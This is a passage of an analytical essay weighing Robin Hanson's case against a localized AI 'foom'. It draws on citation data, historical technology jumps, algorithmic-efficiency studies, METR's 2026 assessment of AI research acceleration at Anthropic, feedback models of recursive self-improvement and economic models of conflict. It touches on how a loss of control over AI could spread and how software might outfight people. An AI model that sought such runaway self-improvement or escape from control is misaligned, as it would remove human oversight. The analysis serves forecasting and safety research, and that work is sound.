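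Hanson told AI Impacts that the most cited papers make up a relatively small fraction of all citations. That's fair for the top 1 percent of papers, which get 12 percent of citations, but the top 10 percent get 44 percent. The wiki notes in *Lumpiness* include the question of whether foom needs more than the usual lumpiness. This is a good question because the test only compares machine learning with other fields. If ordinary innovation is lumpy enough for one project to get far ahead, then finding that machine learning is about as lumpy as other fields doesn't support Hanson's position.

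The match between fields is also looser than he suggested. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked about 750,000 articles in 184 fields. If the curves were identical, about 10 percent of each field's articles would belong to the top 10 percent overall. The actual share ranged from 7 percent in crystallography to 14 percent in research on paper and wood. It was below 9 or above 11 percent in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Most of the mismatch disappeared when they left out uncited articles, but it grew when they counted citations over three years instead of ten, which is a problem for a test of recent research.

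The review *Science of science* (2022) describes how Radicchi and Castellano restored the match in 2012 by also raising each field's adjusted citation counts to a power estimated from the data. This still doesn't support Hanson's argument, because raising a lognormal quantity to a power multiplies its σ, so the method removes the differences in lumpiness that he wanted to detect.

Some evidence on AI itself goes against Hanson's prediction. According to *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), the top fifth of AI papers receive about 80 percent of the citations, and AI papers have more unequal citations than other papers in every field examined. With σ at 1.14, the top fifth would receive only 62 percent. A share of 80 percent implies a σ of about 1.7, at which the top 1 percent would receive about a quarter of all citations. But the study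 covers the use of AI throughout the sciences, so it is only indirect evidence on Hanson's question about machine learning research.

Citations also depend on more than the size of an advance. *Beyond Content* (2025) analyzed 17,942 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and found that authors who were central in the network of collaborators got more citations. The effect looks modest, since adding centrality to a prediction of citations reduced the error by only 2.4 to 4.8 percent. Popularity may distort the extreme cases more. *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions* (2012) found that neither a lognormal curve nor a power law fits the citation counts of the most cited physics papers of the 1980s, and that some of these papers kept gathering citations in a runaway fashion.

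A few days after publishing his test, Hanson noted that it could fail if citations depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose the three best advances in one field are worth 100, 50 and 25, and in another 10,000, 50 and 1. If researchers in both fields cite the second-best advance half as often as the best, and the third a quarter as often as the best, the two fields will have the same citation curve. Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted clear evidence that fields really differ in lumpiness.

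The patent data suggest that citations do compress differences in size. If a is about 0.8 for returns and 4 for citations, and the most valuable patents are also the most cited, citations rise only as the fifth root of value. A patent worth a thousand times as much as another would get about four times the citations. This is close enough to pure ranking to hide large differences between fields. Hanson also suggested comparing the value of patents by topic, which would be a much better test.

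### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts avoided the problem of citations by looking at what machines could do. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate but took only five, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend.

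The researchers looked at 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridges and buildings to explosives and chess programs. They counted a jump as substantial if it was worth at least 10 years of progress and large if worth at least 100. They found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. For many of these, the earlier trend was too unclear to be sure anything unusual had happened. Only ten events clearly caused a large jump. They include the first nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per weight of explosive.

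On average, large and clear jumps accounted for 14 percent of the total progress in a trend. AI Impacts had picked trends it thought likely to contain jumps, so it treats its counts as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. The 86 percent of progress that came outside these jumps is good evidence for Hanson's view, and so is the kind of trend in which jumps appeared.

| What the trend measured | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
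|---|---|---|---|
| A product's features, such as a ship's size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An engineer who ignores cost can break a record for size. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years, as Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history*. The first transatlantic telegraph was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for a short message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words. Neither changed the world as much as you would expect from those figures. Only six of the trends measured how well a product did its job, which is too few to show that useful performance rarely jumps.

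Grace also explains how steady progress can produce a jump. Airplanes got faster every year after 1903, but none could break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, because the record now reflected all the gains in airplane speed since the Wright brothers. Intercontinental missiles brought a similar jump, because a rocket has to fly very fast to travel that far. Anyone who had followed the range and speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

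Intercontinental ballistic missiles are also an example of a sudden advance that wasn't concentrated in one country. The Soviet Union tested the first one in August 1957, and the United States launched its Atlas missile the same year.

AI showed less sign of jumps in this study. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never rose at once by more than ten years' worth of progress at the usual rate. AlexNet, the 2012 program that popularized neural networks for image recognition, wasn't ten years ahead of the trend either, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

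### Two innovations behind most of the efficiency gains

A smooth trend in performance can still come from a few big ideas. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a review by Katja Grace of algorithms for chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem. She found that improvements tended to be incremental and, over several years, fairly smooth. She didn't separate the ideas behind each trend. Researchers at MIT later tried to do this for language models.

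In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured how much computing each innovation saves. A new method that trains a model to the same level with a tenth of the computing counts as a tenfold gain. They removed or replaced parts of small models one at a time, trained the models at several sizes and extrapolated the results to the computing budgets of 2023.

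| Change between 2012 and 2023 | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first change was the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. The LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward, while the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares all the pieces of a passage with one another. The second change corrected a rule that had led developers to make models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Everything else, including better ways to encode word order and keep training stable, added little.

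This looks much lumpier than Hanson expected. But the 22,000-fold gain that Thompson and colleagues cited is about 6.5 times as large as the gain Gundlach and colleagues can explain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from better data, a long tail of small innovations or errors in their extrapolation. Even if small innovations explained the whole gap, the two big changes would still account for about 72 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

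The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. Its largest model had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the result a lot. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the difference. The study stops at 2023, so it leaves out later methods that train models to reason through a problem. It also counts only savings in computing, not improvements in how reliably models train.

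If the result is roughly right, a single idea produced years of smooth progress, because developers kept getting more from it as they bought more chips. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about eightfold in the smallest comparison, about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023. The atomic bomb was the reverse case, in which many small improvements led to one sudden jump. An observer could not infer the size of the ideas from the shape of the performance curve in either case.

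How much a new method appears to improve efficiency also depends on what it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same method, activating only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

Google published the Transformer, and its competitors built their own models on it, so the biggest idea in the field gave its inventors no lasting monopoly. But the gains were very unequal. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a developer with a small computing budget, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might amount to about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of better hardware. The thousandfold gains went to companies that could afford the largest training runs. Those companies are also the most likely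 to discover the next idea like the Transformer, since it may look unremarkable in a small experiment.

The need for computing power also limits what a secret discovery can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a model in which a better algorithm helps only to the extent that there is enough computing power to use it. In that model, a sudden leap in algorithms, even one produced by automated research, would improve a company's AI only up to that limit until the company acquired more chips. A small team with a brilliant idea would therefore have trouble overtaking the world, though a company that already owned a large share of the chips would have less.

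### Who is ahead in 2026

Some concentration across organizations is normal. *Power Law Distributions of Patents as Indicators of Innovation* (2012) studied European patent applications in 22 countries and found that a few applicants often file a very large share of a country's patents. The distribution tends to be more uneven in countries that spend more of their income on research. But many other firms gain from a broad technology by inventing uses for it. *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* distinguishes cheap, incremental uses, which add value in proportion to a firm's existing business, from risky new products that might bring very large returns. Both spread the gains beyond the original inventor, though the incremental uses mostly favor firms that are already big.

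How sudden AI progress looks again depends on the measure. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The best score the foundation reported rose from 0.5 percent around the test's release in March 2026 to 30 percent in July and 62.7 percent in early September. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14 a year that Epoch AI reports since September 2024.

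A single test exaggerates jumps because its tasks are often of similar difficulty. Models fail nearly all of them until they are good enough, and then solve many at once. The odds of success show progress better than the percentage does. A score of 0.5 percent means odds of 1 to 199, and those odds roughly tripled every month, both from March to July and from July to September. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, but the growth in the odds looks far more regular than the score's rise from almost nothing to more than half.

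The software around a model can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the test, and on the same day it scored 99.9 percent on a version that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's working memory. Someone who saw only the second score might credit the whole gain to a breakthrough in the model.

The lead in AI has changed often enough to be evidence against a single runaway project. On ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September. On a broader index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 in early September, and by the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

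But release dates alone can produce frequent changes in the public lead. Suppose one company's internal models are always two months ahead of its rival's, and both companies release a model every six months, three months apart. Each new release will then take the public lead, because three months of progress is more than the two-month gap. An observer would see the lead change four times a year, although the same company was ahead all along. Frequent changes show that the gap is small compared with the time between releases, but not that it is zero.

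Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how fast abilities spread. In September 2026, Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. That made it the best open model, 12 points behind Opus 5.5. If the four-month lag that Chan and colleagues cited still holds, a company has to gain a great deal in four months to pull away from its imitators. But the lag is counted from the closed model's release, so if the company had already used the model privately for six months, the real delay was ten months.

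A laboratory can make a sizable advance and keep it private, which is one of the things Hanson considers rare. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. On the company's own version of the capability index, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on which earlier model marks the start of the change. Anthropic attributed the identifiable gains to its human researchers and kept the details of the advance secret. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. The advance didn't put Anthropic beyond its competitors' reach, since OpenAI's best public model was level with Anthropic's by early September.

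OpenAI has unreleased models too. In October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that nobody outside the company could yet use. Public indexes don't include such a model until its owner lets somebody test it, so they can understate the leader's advantage by however long the owner waits. To measure concentration properly, researchers would need to know when each company first had a given ability internally, and companies rarely publish those dates.

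## Whether AI research speeds itself up

Better AI can speed up research, but the remaining ideas also get harder to find, which Good's argument left out. A version of the research formula that Jones and Tonetti use shows which effect is stronger.

### The feedback model

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. If the same ability takes half the computing, A has doubled. Let L be the amount of research effort. Then

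growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed staff, each doubling of A cuts A's growth rate by 29 percent if β is 0.5, and by half if β is 1.

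With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows whenever β is above zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, starts from the same model. It cites studies that found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has needed more and more research.

AI might supply that extra effort. Suppose AI does all the research, and each time A doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. L then rises in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

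growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The table shows how long successive doublings take when λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of A | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 11.2 months | 15.8 months |
| Fifth | 9.1 months | 36 months |
| Tenth | 6.4 months | 146 months |
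| All ten together | 7.5 years | 47 years |

With β at 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, so full automation isn't enough to cause an explosion. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A takes 7 percent less time than the one before. If that went on forever, A would become infinite after about 15 years, so something else has to stop it. But this explosion starts slowly, and even after A has grown a thousandfold, the doubling time has only fallen by about half.

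### Computing power and experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose effort depends equally on AI labor and on a stock of chips for experiments, E:

L = A^0.5 × E^0.5

If E stays fixed, doubling A raises effort by only 41 percent. The case that accelerated before, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, now slows down, with each doubling taking about 15 percent longer than the last. To keep a steady pace, the company would have to add 59 percent more chips during each doubling. If AI labor can't substitute for experiments at all, extra AI researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use.

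Experiments are a large part of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. One attempt to measure how well extra labor can replace computing was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy test, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would speed up the work nearly as much as doubling both, computing isn't the main limit. It also isn't clear whether larger models need larger experiments. If they do, a company could buy many more chips and still run no more experiments than before.

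AI may also help with only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost 50 million dollars, and AI research makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from 100 million to 50.5 million dollars, and further progress on the cheaper process would save little more. Other improvements have a limit, as when code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. In both cases progress is rapid at first and then slows, and an observer could easily mistake the rapid phase for the start of an explosion.

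### How strong the loop is

In practice, research effort doesn't rise exactly in proportion to A. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore breaks the loop into a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop:

k = (return to research) × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to software quality)

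The return to research is λ ÷ β. The loop sustains itself if k is above 1 and fades if k is below 1, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments had each roughly tripled every year. They measure AI ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which a 1 percent increase in training compute is associated with a rise of about 0.065 points. They assume that a 1 percent improvement in software efficiency is associated with the same rise.

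They found almost no evidence on how research effort responds to AI ability, so they calculated how large the response must be for the loop to sustain itself. A one-point rise in the index must make research at least 15 percent more productive. The extra research eventually makes software about 15 percent better, which raises the index by about another point and starts the next round. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

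The actual figure seems to be lower. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, when the company's models scored about 16 points higher, its staff reported being four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which makes k about 0.6. A one-point gain would lead to another 0.6 points, then 0.36 and so on, for a total of about 2.5 points.

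Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gains, which would make k smaller. But they also expect each new point to help research more than the last, so the loop may be getting stronger. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but could soon.

The result depends heavily on how fast software improves. One estimate, which covers the entire process of building a model, is tenfold a year. At that rate, with research effort still tripling, the threshold would fall from 15 percent to about 7, and the loop would already sustain itself. But tenfold growth is hard to reconcile with the index. Software would add about 15 points a year, and training computing would add another 9 or 10 if it still grows four- to fivefold annually, as it has since 2010. That makes about 24 or 25 points a year, while the best models have gained about 14 to 16. Threefold growth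 in software gives a much closer total of 16 to 18.

Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that runs AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than assumed but software isn't improving faster, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

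Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some kinds of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, but slowly at running a hospital or negotiating a lease. That would not produce Hanson's economy, in which software does nearly all jobs. Narrow progress could still spread, for example if a system built to improve test scores discovered how to learn a new job from very few examples.

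### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at one company. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Cunningham and one of his co-authors work there. Its team spent eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October, and did roughly the work of two or three full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

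METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had given METR test scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staff numbers, internal surveys and about fifteen interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz lists this material and quotes METR's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

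The main measurement compares how fast Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index grew before and after October 2025. Other methods of analysis gave quite different results.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of the index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
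| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |

METR gives two possible reasons why the result is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real, or its models may be less tuned to tests than those of other companies.

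Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more reasons for caution. The index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could turn out too low if AI takes over more of the research.

METR is confident that Anthropic did not get this acceleration by growing its training compute faster. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the increase in pace.

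AI's share was probably smaller at the beginning. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic credited human researchers with the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, and Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also judged that AI probably hadn't made researchers productive enough to explain that model. So some of the progress METR measured probably came from people's good ideas, and that may not continue.

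AI wasn't doing the research by itself, either. Staff told METR they mainly used it as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder. He described METR as concluding that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his.

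Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the removals make the work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

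An earlier disclosure by Anthropic shows why outside access matters. In August, the company told the public that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

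### Faster researchers and faster research

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured for the company as a whole. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had reported about half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

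The two results can both be true. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes about half the time. But people are also poor judges of how much AI helps them, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized a survey that Anthropic used to assess risk for its sample size, framing and how it divided the possible answers.

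Counting what people produce avoids some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that this implies researchers had become more than twice as productive, if a line of code was worth as much as before. For example, if research output rises as the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives twice the output. But an AI system may use more lines than a person for the same job. Some of Kwa's colleagues also disagreed with his conclusion.

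METR ran a trial with software developers that randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. METR (2026) found that some developers were choosing tasks in a way that distorted the results. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, for fear that AI would be disallowed. Because the tasks where AI helps most were being left out, the trial probably underestimated how useful AI is, the opposite of the error in the polls.

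Tests of AI systems working without people give mixed results. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, models generally do better at optimization problems than people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Their judgment seems to be improving. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But test problems differ from the problems that come up in training a real model. If debugging stays hard for AI, it could become the next bottleneck.

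### A loop can double the pace without exploding

Anthropic's doubled pace is consistent with the estimate that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. A self-sustaining loop keeps speeding up even if staff and computing stay fixed. AI companies keep adding both, and a weaker loop still magnifies the effect of those additions.

Suppose added staff and chips would by themselves improve software at a rate g0. If the loop contributes k times the total growth rate g, then g = g0 + k × g, which gives

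g = g0 ÷ (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, software improvement settles at twice the rate it would have without the loop. If k is 0.6, it settles at 2.5 times that rate. If k is 1 or more, no steady rate exists.

If software normally adds about 7 points of a model's 16-point yearly gain, and computing adds the rest, software would have to improve a little more than three times as fast to double the total. That requires a k of about 0.7, which is higher than the 0.6 estimated from staff surveys but still too low for the loop to be self-sustaining. However, the formula gives the rate that growth eventually settles at, so a company that had already doubled its pace after a year might have a higher k.

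A doubling was still more than many informed people expected. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no sign of limits on algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the possible limits changed several times during the study.

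Publicly released models show much less sign of acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, the best of them have improved at close to the same rate since September 2024. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit steady progress with one jump, at Mythos Preview, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Unreleased models may also explain most of the difference between METR's result and the public trend. If so, the acceleration should become visible as those models are released, unless companies keep their best systems for internal use for longer and longer.

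### When fast progress is also local

Foom requires one organization to pull away from all the others, and a company can double its pace without pulling away. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its rival when it doubles its pace. The table shows where the two companies would be a year later, with progress measured in months at the old pace.

| What the rival does | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
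| Doubles its pace at the same time | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| Copies everything four months late | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| Doubles its pace six months later | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| Stays at the old pace | 28 | 12 | 16 |

If both companies double their pace at once, progress is very fast but the gap between them doesn't grow. Measured in time, the gap even shrinks, because the rival can now cover it in two months instead of four. If the rival stays at the old pace, the gap becomes four times as large in a year and keeps growing. METR studied only Anthropic, so its results can't show which row is closest to the truth.

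Leaks of ideas slow down this separation. Suppose the leader makes 200 useful discoveries a month and the rival 100, and a fraction f of each company's discoveries reaches the other. If the discoveries are all different and both can use them, the leader's advantage grows by

(1 − f) × (200 − 100)

discoveries a month. Without leaks, that is 100. If 80 percent of discoveries leak, it is 20, because the leader gets 280 discoveries a month and the rival 260. The leader does twice as much research but moves only 8 percent faster. Hanson is in effect betting that f will stay high.

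Anthropic's redactions are evidence for both sides of that bet. The company evidently has knowledge that it thinks its rivals lack. But it also thinks they could use that knowledge if it were published, so a departing employee could probably take much of it to a rival. Discoveries that depended on one system's unique abilities would be a stronger reason to expect a sudden takeoff, because they would be harder to pass on.

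To measure f, an auditor with access to several companies could compare when each first used a given method. If rivals usually find or copy an important method within a few months, the gains are spreading even if nobody publishes the methods. If the delays get longer as AI does more of the research, the leader is keeping more of the gains to itself. The auditor could publish the dates without revealing the methods.

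A company that sells its best coding model also speeds up research at other companies, because their researchers can use the model too. When METR published the gains it measured, the models behind them were still unreleased. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training one of them in July, so Anthropic could have been using it privately for more than three months. At double speed, three months of research would produce as much progress as six months at the old pace. If a company released each new model to customers as soon as its own researchers had it, most of that advantage would disappear.

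Another feedback loop, through revenue, could keep a leading company ahead even if its ideas leaked. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how better AI brings a company more revenue, which it spends on chips and data to build better AI. Rivals can copy an algorithm, but they have to buy their own chips. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a company increases its share of them only if its own stock grows faster than that. If the company with the fastest research were also steadily increasing its share, and its rivals' research hadn't sped up, that would be strong evidence against Hanson's expectation of dispersed progress.

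## Production, war and theft

A world in which no company pulls ahead of the others could still be violent. Hanson's scenario in *An Outside View of AI Control* is mostly peaceful because he assumes, without arguing for it, that production matters much more than war and theft. If war and theft were more profitable than production, one failure of control could do damage far from where it began.

Economists who model conflict have found that better machines are generally not enough to make an economy peaceful. People who can earn more from work have less reason to steal, but better machines also produce more that can be stolen.

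### How much two rivals would fight

Jack Hirshleifer was one of the economists who, from the late 1980s, started treating fighting as a use of resources that competes with production. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out the standard model. Two equal sides each have resources R, such as labor and land. Each puts an amount F into fighting and the rest into production. The winner then takes everything the two have produced. The chance that side 1 wins is

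F1^m ÷ (F1^m + F2^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive extra fighting effort is. A side that fights twice as hard as its rival wins 59 percent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 percent if m is 1 and 80 percent if m is 2. Each side chooses its fighting effort, F, to maximize its expected income. Side 1's expected income is its chance of winning times total output, 2R − F1 − F2.

The amount of fighting follows in three steps:

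1. When both sides fight equally hard, one more unit of fighting raises a side's chance of winning by m ÷ 4F. Total output is 2(R − F), so the extra unit is worth m(R − F) ÷ 2F.
2. The same unit would have produced one unit of output. The side has an even chance of keeping that output, so the extra fighting costs it one half.
3. Each side adds fighting until the gain equals the cost. Setting m(R − F) ÷ 2F equal to one half gives

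F = mR ÷ (1 + m)

At m = 1, both sides spend half their resources on fighting. Neither gains an advantage from it, and each ends up with half of what it would have had if both had stayed unarmed.

The formula doesn't include productivity. If every unit of resources produced ten times as much, using a unit for fighting would mean giving up ten times as much output, but the prize would also be ten times as large. So an AI economy could waste half its resources on conflict even if it doubled every month.

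If only one side becomes more productive, the other side can win more often. Suppose one side is four times as productive as the other, with equal resources and m = 1. The more productive side puts 42 percent of its resources into fighting, while the other puts in 83 percent because it gives up less output by not working. The less productive side then wins two thirds of the time. This offers people little comfort, since software that outproduced them would probably outfight them as well.

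The model also assumes that even the smallest force always beats an unarmed opponent, which guarantees that somebody will arm. Hirshleifer pointed out that the chance of winning could depend on the difference between the two forces instead of their ratio. In that case a small force gains little, and if extra weapons have a weak enough effect, neither side has a reason to arm. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of either formula, so the model is better for showing which factors matter than for predicting how much people will fight.

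### What law and defense change

Most people who meet a stranger don't have to fight for everything they own. Let κ (kappa) be the fraction of output that the two sides can fight over, while each keeps the rest of its own output whatever happens. Side 1's expected income is now

(1 − κ) × own output + chance of winning × κ × total output

One more unit of fighting gains κ times as much as before, or κm(R − F) ÷ 2F. It costs more than before, because the side would have kept 1 − κ of the lost output for certain and had an even chance of keeping the remaining κ. The cost is therefore 1 − κ ÷ 2. Setting the two equal gives

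F = κmR ÷ (2 − κ + κm)

*Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) uses the same setup with m = 1, which reduces the formula to κR/2. The table shows the share of resources that goes to fighting.

| Fraction of output open to capture (κ) | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Half | 14% | 25% | 40% |
| 10 percent | 2.6% | 5% | 9.5% |
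| 5 percent | 1.3% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

Making property safer reduces fighting much more than making conflict less decisive does. Halving the decisiveness of conflict, m, from 1 to 0.5 reduces fighting by a third when everything is open to capture, while lowering the share open to capture, κ, from 1 to 0.1 reduces it by nine tenths. Courts, police, land registries and good locks lower κ. For Hanson's premise to hold, an AI economy would have to keep κ low, and better production technology does not guarantee that.

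Defense can also have an advantage of its own, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas represent by giving the defender's effort more weight. If a defender wins 80 percent of the time against an equal force, an attacker needs four times the defender's forces for an even chance when m is 1, and sixteen times when m is 0.5.

Two sides might even manage without weapons. Garfinkel and Syropoulos ask when a promise not to arm would hold with nobody to enforce it. An attacker could surprise its unarmed neighbor and take all the contested output, so peace between equals holds only if war would destroy enough to make attacking unprofitable. War has to destroy at least 9 percent of all output if 10 percent is contested, and at least half if all of it is contested.

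Peace is harder to keep when wealth is very unequal, because the poorer side has less to lose. If 10 percent of output is contested and war destroys 20 percent of everything, the poorer side needs to own about 29 percent of total resources before it prefers peace. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that a gift from the richer side can sometimes make up the shortfall. But their model assumes that war destroys the same fraction of output however much the two sides spend on weapons, a weakness that *The Costs of Conflict* criticizes in this whole family of models. A surprise attack on an unarmed neighbor might destroy very little, which would make unarmed peace harder to sustain.

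A mostly peaceful economy need not be fair. It can be peaceful because one group is too weak to resist. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) found that two sides without property rights can cooperate while one dominates the other.

### What conflict costs now

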